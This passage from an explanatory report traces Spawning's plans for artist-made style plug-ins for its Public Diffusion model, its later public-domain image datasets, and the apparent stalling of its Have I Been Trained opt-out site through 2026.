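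Spawning planned to build a business around the modern styles that Public Diffusion lacked. Artists would fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of their own pictures, and sell the result on Source.Plus as a "style plug-in". Each artist would set the price subscribers paid and receive "the bulk" of it. A group of anime artists, for instance, could pool their work to add a style that was absent from the model's training data. Padgett said the team had left modern styles out on purpose, so that an artist's plug-in would not borrow from other living artists.

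This was a better commercial idea than selling downloads at a few cents each, because living artists would be selling what the free collection lacked. It was also closer to a real opt-in, but it depended on a finished model. Meyer said a small group had begun testing the model, and that Spawning aimed to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, for anyone to use "next year". Neither the plug-ins nor the earlier market for downloads appears to have opened to the public.

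### Spawning since 2025

Spawning counted more than 4,000 downloads of PD12M in the first week, and in June 2026 Hugging Face's count of recent downloads was still in the low thousands. Spawning continued to work on datasets into 2025. Its Hugging Face page lists megalith-cc0, with 2.39 million rows, last updated in June 2025, and pd-extended, last updated that July. The first is probably a selection from *Megalith-10m*, another developer's list on Hugging Face of about ten million Flickr photographs with few or no copyright restrictions. If so, it gave Spawning more recent photographs, which PD12M badly needed.

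By June 2026 the promised model had not appeared on the same page, which showed five datasets and no public models. The page still named Meyer, Padgett and their co-author Cullen Miller as members of the organisation.

Have I Been Trained fared worse. The last site update listed in *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in a catalogue of AI data projects, is a feature called Face Reveal, from September 2025. By spring 2026 the catalogue listed the site as under maintenance and the registry as apparently "in a transitional state". In May an artist recommended the site in the comments under The Human-Made Art Society's *The EU Just Gave Artists Real Teeth. Time to Use Them*. Another reader found it under maintenance, and the artist replied that it seemed to have been that way for some time. Artists would have been unable to search the site for their work that spring. It is unclear whether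 developers could still query the registry.

Neither Meyer nor the company appears to have publicly explained the maintenance or announced a closure. The closest thing to a statement that the attempt is over is the word "attempted" in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's biography of Dryhurst, which also calls Spawning's tools influential in policy discussion. But a biography of one founder is weak evidence about a company that Meyer ran.

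PD12M depends less on Spawning because its licence lets anyone copy and share it, and AWS stores the images. In June 2026, AWS's *PD12M* page still named Spawning as the manager and said the data would change as infringing works were found. Those corrections still require someone at Spawning to review reports of infringement.
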